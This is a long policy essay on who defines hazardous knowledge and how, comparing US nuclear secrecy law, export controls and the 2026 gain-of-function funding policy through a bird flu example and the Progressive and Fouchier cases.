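# Who Decides What Knowledge Is Too Dangerous for AI, and on What Authority

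## What a list of hazardous knowledge is, and who keeps one

Hazardous knowledge is information whose spread could help someone cause serious harm, whether or not it also has good uses. The US Congress defined one kind in law in 1946, when it created a special category for atomic secrets. Later definitions covered exports and biology research. More recently, AI companies have begun to write their own, because a model trained on a great deal of published science can explain it to anyone who asks.

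Most of this knowledge is dual use, meaning it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that comes from spreading, or possibly spreading, true information that may do harm or enable someone to do it. Hazardous knowledge is the information that carries this risk. False information can also do harm, but this definition excludes it.

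Bostrom distinguishes several ways information can be hazardous, and three matter for anyone drawing up a list. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general notion that a capable person could work out alone; the bare fact that a nuclear bomb is possible was once an example. An attention hazard comes from pointing at something already public, since an adversary with countless options gains from learning which ones experts fear. A published list of dangerous topics can therefore be a small hazard itself. Secrecy carries a similar risk, because clumsy suppression reveals to an adversary that the hidden information is valuable.

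Bostrom's paper catalogues these harms but leaves aside how common or serious they are and how they compare with the benefits of openness, which the keeper of a list has to decide. Almost any fact could help some wrongdoer, so a list needs a cut-off. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, reserves the phrase "information hazard of concern" for information that someone could misapply, with little or no modification, to threaten public health, agriculture, the environment or national security on a broad scale. RAND took that wording from a US policy on biology research that the government has since replaced.

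A rule can also restrict an object such as enriched uranium, information such as a bomb design, research such as an experiment on a new way to enrich uranium, or what an AI model will say about any of these. Guards can lock up uranium and inspectors can weigh it, but once a design is out, people can easily copy it. Research produces knowledge that nobody has yet, so whoever restricts it must guess the result. An AI model composes its answer on the spot, often for a stranger, and the company has moments to decide whether to let it through.

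### Three forms of definition

The simplest form is the named list, which names the items, agents or technologies it covers. One example is the US list of "select agents", the pathogens and toxins that a laboratory needs federal approval to hold. Such a list is very useful to a laboratory manager, who can look up a virus and know whether the rules cover it, but it typically has gaps. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, grant that lists of pathogens draw clear lines. But biotechnology increasingly works by moving parts of organisms around to create new traits, and a dangerous combination may not be on the list. They add that a list can create false security, because people stop looking for what is not on it. They would keep lists for controlling access to whole organisms and use something else for AI.

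An outcome criterion covers anything that could produce a stated result, without a list of names. For example, a rule covering any experiment likely to make a virus spread more easily between people would automatically apply to a virus discovered next year. The drawback is that such criteria are vague. A 2024 US policy, which Pannu and colleagues cite with approval, gave its highest priority to work that could enhance a pathogen so that it "may pose a significant threat to public health". What that covers depends mostly on how reviewers interpret "may" and "significant", and two careful reviewers could disagree about the same proposal. A researcher learns whether her work is covered only when somebody makes that decision.

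The third form, specific to AI, is the capability threshold, a level of ability at which a model's developer says stronger safeguards are needed. For instance, a developer might promise to add safeguards once its model can give real help to an untrained person who wants to make a biological weapon. A threshold is only as good as the test for it. Pannu and colleagues found that the published biosecurity studies of AI models were few and small, looked mainly at language models, and started from different assumptions about which threats mattered.

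One way around the problem is to measure something easier. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report models trained mainly on biological sequence data if the training used more than 10^23 computing operations. Anyone with the training records can count operations, but the count may not track danger. The next administration revoked the order in January 2025, ending the reporting requirement.

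### Three regimes

Export control law is the oldest of the three regimes compared here. In the United States, the Commerce Department controls goods and technology with both civilian and military uses, and the State Department controls arms. Both sets of controls cover information as well as objects. They restrict what a person may send abroad and what a person may tell a foreign colleague inside the country, because the law treats such a disclosure as an export to the colleague's country.

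US policy on dangerous biology research restricts what researchers may do. The federal government writes the policy, and the agencies that fund the life sciences apply it, mainly by attaching conditions to their funding. From 2012, its central category was "dual-use research of concern". In 2026, the government replaced that with "dangerous gain-of-function research", which roughly means work that makes a biological agent more dangerous and could significantly harm society.

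AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind run the third regime, each for its own models. A company's frontier safety framework is a published policy on which severe risks the company tracks and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. Safety classifiers do much of the daily restricting. These are separate models that scan requests and answers and block or reroute those they classify as forbidden. The companies are restricting an odd kind of speech, the output of a machine. Some also restrict what a model learns during training.

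### Information that is secret from birth

An older American law, the Atomic Energy Act, resembles all three regimes but goes further than any of them. The historian Alex Wellerstein describes its origins in *Can Trump Just Declare Nuclear Secrets Unclassified?* (2022). In the months after the Second World War, the War Department backed a bill that would have let a new commission make its own secrecy rules. Scientists from the wartime bomb project feared that secrecy would keep spreading, and their lobbying defeated the bill. Senator Brien McMahon's replacement contained almost no secrecy provisions. Then the general who had run the bomb project leaked news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, and McMahon's committee rewrote the bill, turning a section on the "dissemination of information" into one on the "control of information".

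The result was a category called Restricted Data, which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing the material for them, or using that material for power. Congress deliberately made the category as wide as it could and gave the commission power only to remove information from it. McMahon reasoned that an agency that could not add to its secrets could not take secrecy too far.

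A fact can therefore be secret because of its content, even if no official has classified it. Lawyers and historians call such information "born secret". Wellerstein points out that, on the government's reading, a private citizen who came up with a weapon design at home would already hold a state secret. The U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data* applies to anyone who has the data, "lawfully or unlawfully". Passing it on with intent to injure the United States can bring life imprisonment, and doing so with mere "reason to believe" that someone will use it to injure the country can bring up to ten years.

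Officials have rarely tested in court whether this can be enforced against a private citizen. Wellerstein describes the doctrine as working mostly by persuading journalists, academics and companies to comply voluntarily. The Energy Department, which inherited the commission's role, has also softened it. Under the department's current rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), new information within the definition still counts as secret until an official reviews it, but basic science, including biology and medicine, is initially presumed to be open. If significant doubt remains after the review, the official may not classify the information. Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy may classify what a private person has produced without a government contract, and they must do so in writing. It is not obvious how this last safeguard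 fits with a statute that covers "all data" from the start.

The only real test came in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance writer with no security clearance, had used open sources and interviews to write an article for *The Progressive*, a small left-wing magazine, on how a hydrogen bomb works. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin found that the magazine sent the Energy Department a copy on February 27 and asked it to check the technical details. The department replied that much of the article was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those parts. The editors refused, and the government sued on March 8.

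Morland and the editors argued that any diligent reader could find the same facts. The government answered that public facts can become dangerous "when drawn together, synthesized and collated", and that the state may then suppress the synthesis. This part of the case is the most relevant to AI, because drawing together scattered published facts is a large part of what a language model does.

The judge, Robert Warren, sided with the government, with visible discomfort. He wrote that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide: "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement." But it might help a medium-sized country avoid some dead ends. He accepted that recognising the relevant facts takes skill, so a fact could be public while its significance stayed hidden. He decided the case by comparing the two possible errors. A wrong ruling against the magazine would badly damage press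 freedom, while a wrong ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". On those terms, it is hard to see how the magazine could have won. The same reasoning would justify suppressing almost anything, provided the imagined harm is large enough and nobody asks how probable it is.

Warren recognized the difficulty. The Federation of American Scientists had urged a settlement out of court and warned that a technology such as recombinant DNA might one day raise the same conflict between danger and public debate. Warren offered the parties a panel of five mediators, made up of two weapons scientists, two people from the media, and a lawyer or retired judge as chair. Mediation required both sides to agree, and it did not go ahead. Warren issued a preliminary injunction, to his knowledge the first of its kind against an American publication.

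According to Wellerstein, the government struggled on appeal to connect drawings of general weapon concepts to any particular future harm, and Morland's lawyers showed convincingly how he had assembled the article from unclassified material. The government also let classified information slip during the proceedings. The appeal judges seemed inclined to think that the born-secret provision might be unconstitutional. On September 16, a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter from a computer programmer interested in nuclear weapons, giving his own account of the bomb. The government declared the matter moot because there was no secret left to protect. The decision of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit, *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), is dated October 1 and gives only the word "dismissed", without reasons.

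*The Progressive* published the article in November. Morland's version is now the standard public picture of the hydrogen bomb, and Wellerstein thinks the attempt to censor it made it credible, much as Bostrom's remarks on suppression would predict. Parker (2009), in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, says Warren's opinion still serves as a precedent for classification cases. It is a weak precedent because it is a single trial judge's preliminary order, based on written statements, and binds no other court. It remains an open question whether Congress may make a private person's idea secret from the moment the person thinks of it.

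### A virologist's request

Bird flu makes a better running example than the bomb because all three regimes can apply to it. Suppose a virologist at an American university asks an AI model to help plan a study of how a bird flu virus comes to infect mammals, including people. The findings could help health agencies decide which outbreaks to watch, but they could also help someone who wanted to start a pandemic.

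Scientists have argued over this kind of research before. *Living Framework* cites the 2011 controversy, when groups in the United States and the Netherlands separately engineered mutant bird flu viruses, and the renewed debate in 2024 over a paper on how the form found in cattle might adapt to humans.

The virologist means no harm, but she could get three different answers because the three regimes use different criteria. Export law may apply if she shares the plan with a foreign colleague. The biology policy applies according to the experiment and what it might produce. The AI company judges the request, perhaps without knowing who sent it, and whether its strictest safeguards apply may depend on how capable the model is.

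Four questions apply to every list that might hinder her. We can answer them for the nuclear rules and compare the other lists against those answers.

- By what right does the keeper decide? For Restricted Data, Congress set the boundary by statute and left an agency to work inside it.
- How openly? The Code of Federal Regulations prints the definition, the presumptions and the tests that officials apply. The detailed guides are another matter: even where a guide is not itself classified, agencies must limit it to people who need to know.
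- With what appeal? Any member of the public may propose that the Energy Department declassify something, and people with access may formally challenge a classification. The last word within the process belongs to an official of the same department.
- Who revises the list, and how? The U.S. Code's *42 U.S.C. § 2162* requires continuous review, and the department must re-examine its guides at least every five years. Officials can release data from the category, but only Congress can widen its definition.

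## How export control law defines controlled information

Under export control law, a government lists goods that it wants to keep from certain countries, then extends the restriction to the know-how behind those goods. Whether the law covers a fact depends on which listed item it relates to, how closely, and whether it is already public, and very little on how dangerous the fact is.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the Export Administration Regulations, which control dual-use goods. It keeps the Commerce Control List and calls the information behind the listed goods "technology". The State Department runs the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which control arms. It keeps the US Munitions List and calls the equivalent information "technical data". The Commerce rules matter most to a virologist because natural pathogens are on the Commerce list.

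### From a listed item to controlled information

An exporter starts with the object that the information concerns. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Definitions of Terms* explains that the Commerce Control List has ten categories, each with the same five groups: equipment, test and production equipment, materials, software and technology. Highly pathogenic bird flu is in entry 1C351, where the 1 stands for the category that includes microorganisms and toxins, and the C stands for materials. Technology entries have an E in the same place and refer back to the objects. Entry 1E001, for example, covers technology for developing or producing many items, including everything in 1C351.

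Control also depends on whether the information is "required" for the object. The bureau defines technology as information necessary for developing, producing, using or repairing an item. It can take any form, including a conversation or what a visitor learns by looking at a machine. *Export Controlled Technology*, a guide from the US national laboratory SLAC, defines "development" as all the stages before serial production, such as design research, and "production" as the stages from product engineering to quality assurance. Much ordinary engineering would fit this description.

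The word "required" limits control to the information "peculiarly responsible" for the feature that put an item on the control list. In an example from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the list controls a product only if it runs at 400 MHz or faster. Techniques A, B and C together can make a version that reaches only 399 MHz, so none of them is required. Adding D and E brings the product to 400 MHz or faster, so the law controls D and E. A manufacturer may still need A, B and C to build the faster version, but the law doesn't control them because they are just as useful for making the uncontrolled one.

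The test is easy to apply when an entry sets a numerical limit, such as a speed. Many entries contain no number, and for those the Bureau of Industry and Security uses the dictionary meaning of the item. It gives the example of a military aircraft, where any technology peculiar to making an aircraft for military use counts, "regardless of significance". A trivial detail can therefore be controlled while an important general technique is not. Under the bureau's *General Technology and Software Notes*, required technology also remains controlled when a firm applies it to a less restricted product.

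The State Department's definition of *technical data* is similar. In the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, the term covers information required to design, make, operate, repair, test or modify a defense article. It expressly excludes general scientific, mathematical and engineering principles that schools and universities commonly teach.

Controlled information is restricted only when someone exports it. Exporting includes sending the information abroad or releasing it within the United States to a foreign person, roughly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, a conversation or an email can be a release, and so can letting someone inspect equipment, if it reveals the technology. Lawyers call a release to a foreign person within the country a deemed export,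 and it counts as an export to the recipient's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency.

The rule affects everyday hiring. In *Foreign Talent, Domestic Risk*, the lawyer Upadhyay (2026) notes that an employer petitioning for an H-1B work visa must certify whether sharing its technology with the worker requires an export licence. Boeing agreed to pay $51 million over violations that included giving foreign persons unauthorized access to defense technical data. A wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison.

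### Why publication frees information

Information that meets all these tests can still be excluded from control. The Commerce rules don't apply to unclassified information that is "published", meaning that the public can get it without restrictions on sharing it further. Information in a library book, at an open conference or on a public website counts. So does a manuscript sent to a foreign co-author or a journal's reviewers, provided the author intends it to become public if the journal accepts it.

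A separate exclusion covers fundamental research, which the Bureau of Industry and Security defines as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results people in the field ordinarily publish and share broadly. The researchers must not have accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. The results are exempt even before publication, as long as the researchers intend to publish them. Two smaller exclusions cover patents and the content of courses listed in university catalogues.

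Two teams that discover technique D in the same week can face different rules. If one works for a company that keeps the technique in a confidential file, the company may need a licence before it shows the file to a foreign engineer in the same building. If the other is a university group that plans to publish a paper, it can discuss D with its foreign students straight away. Once the paper is out and anyone can read it, the same information in the company's file is no longer controlled either, even though D and what it can do have not changed.

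Uncontrolled information can also become controlled. If the university group decides to keep D to itself, the technique is subject to the regulations from that decision on. Oddly, a scientist who withholds a worrying method out of caution brings it under export control, while publishing it would have kept it outside. One could defend this because the controls then help protect what the scientist withheld, but the law doesn't require scientists to withhold anything in the first place.

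Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* justifies the exclusions on the grounds that controlling what everyone can read would be futile and would hinder legitimate research and public debate. That is a good argument about information already in circulation. It is weaker for a paper that has not yet appeared, because publishing the paper is what spreads the information, and the Commerce definition does not require an official to approve publication.

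The State Department's rules are stricter on this point. Stony Brook University's *Regulatory Definitions of Publicly Available, Public Domain, and Published Overview* reproduces the text, which lists the channels that put information in the "public domain", including bookstores, public libraries, patents and open conferences in the United States. Any other public release counts only if the responsible government department has approved it, so posting technical data on a website is not enough by itself. The exclusion for fundamental research is also narrower and covers only accredited institutions of higher learning in the United States.

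The Commerce rules still control a few things after publication. These include some encryption software, and computer files that are ready to load into a machine tool or 3D printer to make a firearm or its frame, even if someone has posted the files online. The files are controlled because they leave so little work for the person who downloads them, whereas a printed description of the same gun part would not be controlled. The regulations make no similar exception for pathogens.

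### The international lists behind the American one

Much of the Commerce Control List comes from agreements between governments, because one country's restriction on a machine achieves little if its neighbour sells the machine freely. The Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional weapons and dual-use goods such as electronics, sensors and navigation equipment, along with their technology. Its participating governments revise the list together, and each then changes its own rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Administration Regulations Implementation of Wassenaar Arrangement 2019 Plenary Decisions* (2021) rewrote parts of the American list to match the members' decisions.

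The Australia Group does the same for chemical and biological weapons. Its members have agreed on common controls for certain chemicals, biological agents, production equipment and related technology. According to a rule in the Federal Register (2023), the US government's official journal, the group has 43 members and is the source of nearly everything in the American entries for human and animal pathogens, their genes, and plant pathogens.

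Entry 1C351 of *The Commerce Control List*, in the eCFR, names 58 viruses or groups of viruses, from African horse sickness to yellow fever, as well as 22 kinds of bacteria, 22 toxins or families of toxins, and two fungi. The United States has added one item of its own, a Siberian subtype of tick-borne encephalitis virus, because it was on the domestic list of select agents.

Officials consider danger when they decide what to list. Another rule in the Federal Register (2024) added neosaxitoxin, a nerve toxin, to the US control list after the Australia Group found that it was highly toxic and resistant to heat and so might serve as a weapon. Once a toxin is listed, an exporter only has to recognise its name. This avoids much argument, but it also binds the exporter to the judgment officials made when they listed the toxin.

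The entry for bird flu, for example, covers only some strains. A strain qualifies if it scores above 1.2 on a standard index of how badly it harms six-week-old chickens, or if it kills at least 75% of the four- to eight-week-old chickens that researchers infect with it. Strains of the H5 and H7 subtypes can also qualify if their genes contain a telltale pattern. These tests measure the threat to poultry, so a strain that was mild in chickens but spread well between people could fall outside the entry, even though it would be far more alarming to a public health official.

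Entry 1C353 extends the control to genes and genetically modified organisms, with stricter rules for viruses than for bacteria. A gene specific to a listed bacterium is controlled only if it poses a significant hazard or could make another organism better at causing disease, which adds a small outcome criterion to a list of named agents. This condition doesn't apply to viruses, and the University of Utah's *Restricted Biological Agents Guide* warns researchers that genes of listed viruses are controlled even when they are not harmful themselves.

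The related technology has two main entries. Entry 1E001 covers information required to develop or produce the listed organisms and genes, and 1E351 covers information on disposing of them. Neither covers "use" technology, and 1E001 leaves out vaccines. The categories of development, production and use make more sense for machines such as radars, because it is less obvious when a scientist "develops" a virus that already exists in nature. The bureau's definitions help a little with modified organisms, because changing the design of an existing item creates a new item, and information about the new design counts as technology for developing or producing it.

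### A colleague answers the virologist

Suppose the virologist takes her request to a human colleague, a bird flu specialist elsewhere in the United States. If she is a US citizen, the colleague's answer is not an export, whatever it contains and whatever she plans to do with it. Suppose instead that she is a visiting scientist whose only citizenship is South African. Any controlled information the colleague gives her is then a deemed export to South Africa.

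The colleague first has to check whether the strain is on the list, which covers strains that meet the chicken tests but not ordinary seasonal human flu. The next question is what the answer would help her do. Advice on comparing virus samples from infected birds and mammals is probably uncontrolled, since it concerns studying a virus, not making one. Advice on building an altered strain is much more likely to be controlled. Even then, by the logic of the 400 MHz example, routine methods that work on any flu virus would stay uncontrolled, and only steps peculiar to the listed strain would count as required. The Munitions List also covers some modified biological agents, and the State Department's rules would apply to those.

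If part of the answer does count as required technology, the result depends on where the colleague got it:

- If it comes from a published paper, it is free.
- Unpublished results from the colleague's own fundamental research are also free, provided the colleague intends to publish them.
- A vaccine company's internal protocol is subject to the regulations, and sharing it may need a licence. It does not help that the virologist's own project is fundamental research, because that exclusion covers what the research produces and not controlled technology that someone hands over to make it possible.
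- If the colleague works out a new plan from a dozen published papers and sends it to her privately, the answer is unclear.

All four replies could contain the same instructions. The company's protocol may need a licence even though it would reach only one scientist, whom the colleague knows, while nobody needs permission to share the journal version, which is available to every government and would-be terrorist in the world.

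The privately assembled plan is the hardest case. Just Security argues, about AI models, that combining scattered public facts can create information that no publication contained, and that an answer written for one recipient is not a publication. Both points seem to apply to a human expert too. But every fact in the plan is uncontrolled, and if the colleague meant to publish it, one of the exclusions would probably cover it. The regulations set no threshold for how much synthesis turns public facts into something new. The government faced the same problem in the *Progressive* case, where it argued that collecting public facts could create a secret. Nuclear law has a definition broad enough to support that claim, whereas export law starts from the premise that published information is uncontrolled.

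This definition works well for a company with a secret process for making a listed product. It covers the know-how peculiar to making that product and leaves out textbooks, which suits the purpose of keeping a specific technical lead from specific countries. It does much less to control general skill. An experienced virologist can spend months teaching a foreign student how to plan experiments, spot contaminated samples and work out why a culture has died, without passing on anything peculiar to a listed virus. That training could matter more to a weapons programme than any single protocol. A separate rule in the regulations restricts specific activities by Americans, anywhere in the world, that relate to the spread of biological weapons, but it does not make the knowledge itself controlled.

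## How US biology policy defines research too dangerous to fund

The US government refuses to fund biology experiments that fit its definition of dangerous research. This policy concerns experiments that scientists have not yet done, while export control law mostly concerns information that somebody already has.

The current definition comes from the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which the White House science office issued on July 20. The policy replaced a series of policies going back to 2012 and moved away from lists of named pathogens. Of the definitions compared here, this one comes closest to relying on outcomes alone.

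### Seven outcomes and a judgment about harm

Research counts as dangerous gain-of-function research if it meets two conditions. The first is that it "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" at least one of seven outcomes with a biological agent:

- making the agent's effects more harmful, which includes creating "mirror organisms", hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image versions of life's normal molecules
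- disrupting a helpful immune response to the agent, or weakening a vaccine against it
- helping the agent resist drugs or other treatments, or evade detection
- making the agent more stable, or easier to transmit or disperse
- changing which species or tissues the agent infects
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to the agent
- creating or rebuilding an agent that is extinct or eradicated, such as the 1918 flu virus

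The other condition is that the research "could result in significant negative societal consequences". The policy's examples include a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system, and trade losses in an important farm commodity. An information hazard can also count, so the harm could come from someone else reading about the method, not only from the microbe in the laboratory.

Because the seven outcomes are so broad, whether research counts as too dangerous depends mostly on this judgment about consequences. A "biological agent" is any microorganism, or part of one, that can harm any living thing or spoil food or equipment. Any change in the species it infects counts as one of the outcomes, whether or not the change makes it more dangerous to people. For example, a laboratory that adapts a human virus to mice to test a drug has changed the virus's host range. Whether the government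 may fund that laboratory depends on whether the adapted virus could do significant harm to society, and the policy doesn't quantify "could" or "significant".

Some research will help to produce vaccines and treatments, and under a footnote, reviewers should also weigh that benefit against the possible harm. The definition of dangerous research therefore includes an assessment of how useful the research is, so two reviewers who agree exactly on an experiment's risk could still disagree about whether it is dangerous gain-of-function research.

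Federal agencies may not fund dangerous gain-of-function research. After a review, they may fund "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, which could lead to one of the same outcomes and have the same consequences. The two categories differ mainly in likelihood. An experiment that aims at an outcome, or runs a substantial risk of it, cannot be funded. An experiment has the "potential" for an outcome if relevant experts would expect it with "a non-trivial likelihood", which excludes results that are technically possible but highly unlikely. The policy again gives no number, so reviewers have to decide when a non-trivial likelihood becomes a substantial risk.

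The review is meant to keep approved projects from crossing that line. Investigators must submit a risk mitigation plan with changes to the experiment that ensure no dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research takes place. The policy's definitions add that this is not a plan for allowing "DGOF or potential DGOF research", which is confusing because the review can approve potential DGOF research. Perhaps the drafters meant that a project should stop being "potential" DGOF research once the changes are in place, but the agencies will have to settle this in their guidance.

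### The virologist applies for a grant

Suppose the virologist wants federal money to study how bird flu comes to infect mammals. If she compares the genes of viruses that others have collected from infected birds and mammals, she changes no virus and seeks none of the seven outcomes. If she alters bird flu so that it passes more easily between mammals, she seeks at least two of them, and a flu that spread between people could overwhelm hospitals. The government would almost certainly refuse to fund that experiment.

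A design in between is harder to classify. She might grow samples from wild birds in mammalian cells to see which strains infect them best. She doesn't intend to change the viruses, but flu viruses mutate as they multiply, and one might adapt to the cells. If experts thought there was a modest chance of this, the work would be potential dangerous gain-of-function research. If they thought it fairly likely, the government could not fund it as designed.

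The virologist herself is the first to classify the cell experiment. Before applying, she must decide whether her work meets either definition and attest to her answer in writing. An official at her university certifies that the application is truthful. Because she thinks the experiment might qualify, she must also write an initial analysis of its risks and benefits with the university's review body. That body has at least five members with relevant expertise and no conflict of interest, and the policy encourages universities to include local residents.

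If the funding agency is interested, the researcher and the review body write a full assessment and a risk mitigation plan. The agency passes these to a separate review body that serves the whole government. The policy calls this an "independent third-party" body, although the funding agencies set it up and government officials sit on it with subject experts. It should make a recommendation within 90 days where practicable, or within 30 in an expedited review for an emergency or a national security need. The funding agency then decides.

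If the virologist had attested that her work was not covered, this extra review would have started only if somebody caught the mistake. The funding agency has to check the attestations on proposals it is considering, and the central body may randomly audit up to 25% of negative attestations each year. There is no minimum, so the body could audit very few and still comply.

A researcher's duties continue after she receives the grant. If a virus in her cell cultures changes in a way that may meet the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research, she must stop work at once and tell the agency within 24 hours. If she fails to recognise and report such a change, she can lose the grant and be barred from federal life sciences funding for up to five years. Her university can face the same penalties. Grant recipients must also confirm that compliance is "material" to the government's decision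 to pay them, so a false attestation could make them liable under the federal law on false claims.

The risk mitigation plan may also limit how she shares her methods. If she accepts such a limit for national security reasons, her work could lose the exclusion from export controls for fundamental research, depending on how officials word the condition.

If a private foundation paid for the prohibited version at a university that receives federal life sciences funds, the policy would not forbid the work, but the university would have to report it to its main funding agency each year. A company with no federal funding is only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures, though ignoring them may hurt its chances of getting federal money later. According to the policy, stopping all such research would take further legislation.

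### Designs that exist only on a computer

Both definitions cover research "with a biological agent", and a design on a computer is not a biological agent. If a grant proposal includes plans to make a dangerous agent, the policy applies even if software produced the design. But the government does not prohibit purely computational research, including the use of models to design new agents, unless it involves an "entity of concern". This exception covers research in certain foreign countries, and research outside the United States by certain institutions or people. Officials are to list these countries, institutions and people.

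A federally funded laboratory could therefore train an AI model to propose flu genomes that might spread more easily between mammals. The ban would apply once someone planned to build one of those genomes. The policy also doesn't govern the virologist's conversation with an AI model. She could ask for help designing the prohibited experiment, and she would have to classify it only when she proposed or started the research.

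There are decent reasons to restrict laboratory work but exempt modelling. Nobody knows whether a proposed genome works until somebody tests it, and a ban on modelling could easily cover similar models that help scientists design vaccines and interpret outbreaks. But the exemption is in tension with the policy's own recognition that an information hazard can harm society. A laboratory could publish a design that it may not build with federal money, and a reader with other funding could try to build it. As models get better at proposing designs that work, the remaining laboratory step provides less protection.

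Companies that make DNA to order could provide some of that protection. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) describes a June 2026 open letter in which signatories including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked lawmakers to require screening and recordkeeping for online orders of synthetic DNA. Most people have lacked the knowledge to make biological weapons, and the signatories said AI may change that. For now, the White House plans to convene a group of agencies to monitor developments in AI.

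### The list of select agents

The funding policy no longer uses lists, but the Federal Select Agent Program still regulates listed pathogens and toxins. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) explains that no overarching federal law governs laboratory safety and security with enforceable penalties. The Select Agent Program is a partial exception, because it covers anyone who possesses, uses or transfers the listed agents, regardless of who funds the work.

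The health and agriculture departments list these agents in federal regulations, which they amend through rulemaking, with public notice and comment. Someone who knowingly keeps a listed agent without registering can go to prison. Highly pathogenic bird flu is on the agriculture department's part of the list, so the virologist must register even to store a qualifying strain in a freezer.

The program regulates microbes but mostly not knowledge about them, so a scientist without a sample of a listed virus could still write down everything she knows about it. A named list can miss a new virus, but using one makes some sense for rules backed by prison, since it would be harsh to jail a scientist for misjudging a "non-trivial likelihood". The loss of federal funds for five years does depend on such judgments, though, and it could end many academic careers.

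### The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

The best-known test of such judgments began in 2011. Ron Fouchier's team at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin had each made a form of bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, whose respiratory systems resemble ours. Fouchier planned to publish in *Science* and Kawaoka in *Nature*. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, asked them to leave out the details that would let others repeat the work.

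In March 2012, after the teams revised their papers, the board reversed itself and supported full publication. The board was unanimous about Kawaoka's paper but divided over Fouchier's, according to CIDRAP's *Dutch officials approve publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study*, from an infectious disease news service at the University of Minnesota. The US government then dropped its objection, as PoultryMed's *Dutch government approve publication of H5N1 study* (2012) reported.

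If reviewers had applied the 2026 definition when the teams first sought funding, they would have had little trouble with the seven outcomes, because making bird flu spread between mammals changes its host range and its transmissibility. Many scientists had thought such spread rare or even impossible for H5N1, but the word "seeks" covers an experiment's aim even if the experiment is unlikely to succeed. The reviewers would have argued about the consequences, with less evidence than a board of experts had when it judged the finished results. Even that board changed its advice within months and could not agree on one of the two papers.

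The comparison is imperfect because the board was deciding whether to publish results that already existed. Someone could consistently think that the teams should never have done the experiments but that other scientists should see the results once they existed. Refusing to fund an experiment avoids having to suppress a finished paper, but it also means nobody learns whether the fear was justified.

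Scientists still dispute how useful the results were. In *What the heck is 'gain-of-function'?* (Czopek, 2026), the microbiologist Michael Imperiale argues that health authorities could watch for the same mutations in birds and act before the virus reached people. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch doubts that laboratory findings apply so directly in nature, because evolution is partly random and even very similar strains can behave differently. If Lipsitch is right, the papers were less useful for surveillance but could still have given a capable wrongdoer a starting point.

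### The Dutch export licence

Fouchier's own government told him he needed an export licence before he could send his manuscript to *Science*. No European government had required one for a scientific paper before. According to UNODA (2021), the United Nations disarmament office, the American debate took Dutch officials by surprise, and they saw the licence as the only tool they had.

Fouchier at first planned to submit the paper without an export licence. A ministry spokeswoman warned that he could face up to six years in prison and $102,000 in fines, according to CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*. He then applied for the licence under protest, received it on April 27, 2012, and published the paper in *Science*.

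The legal argument was about whether Fouchier's experiment was applied or fundamental research. Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) explains that European Union rules require export controls on applied research in the life sciences but exempt fundamental research. The experiment doesn't fit clearly into either category. It addressed a basic question in biology, how a bird virus adapts to mammals, but it also produced a way to make a virus adapt.

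Erasmus took the government to court over the principle. In September 2013, judges in Haarlem upheld the licence requirement because, according to DutchNews' *‘Publishing research about disease-carrying virus needs export permit’* (2013), publication would have breached European rules on the spread of biological weapons. Similar Dutch studies would therefore need a licence too. An appeal court in Amsterdam annulled the ruling in mid-2015, reasoning that Fouchier had applied for and received his licence, so the lower court had no live dispute to decide. As with the hydrogen bomb article in 1979, the case ended without settling whether the government could restrict publication.

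US Commerce Department rules require no licence to send a journal a manuscript meant for publication, so two similar papers on the same danger could be treated in opposite ways because one came from Rotterdam and the other from Wisconsin. The Dutch government made its decision after the virus existed and Fouchier had described the work at a conference in Malta, so officials could control only the details.

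Yandell reported in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that the bird flu researchers voluntarily paused their work until January 2013, and that the US government announced new rules for such research the following month. The argument continued, and in July 2026, the week after the White House approved the new policy, Senator Rand Paul brought up Fouchier's ferret experiments again at a hearing, according to Gounder (2026) in *Fauci hearing fact-check*.

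### What researchers object to

The government's basic reason for the ban is that the benefits of some experiments cannot justify their risks "in any circumstance". In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), Jay Bhattacharya presents the ban as the first explicit prohibition of its kind. He directs the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest federal funder of medical research, and had promised the public strong and transparent oversight. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a summary from ASPR, the health department's preparedness office, argues that "a single, clear standard" will replace several complex and subjective ones, and that a public-facing review body will help restore trust in the field.

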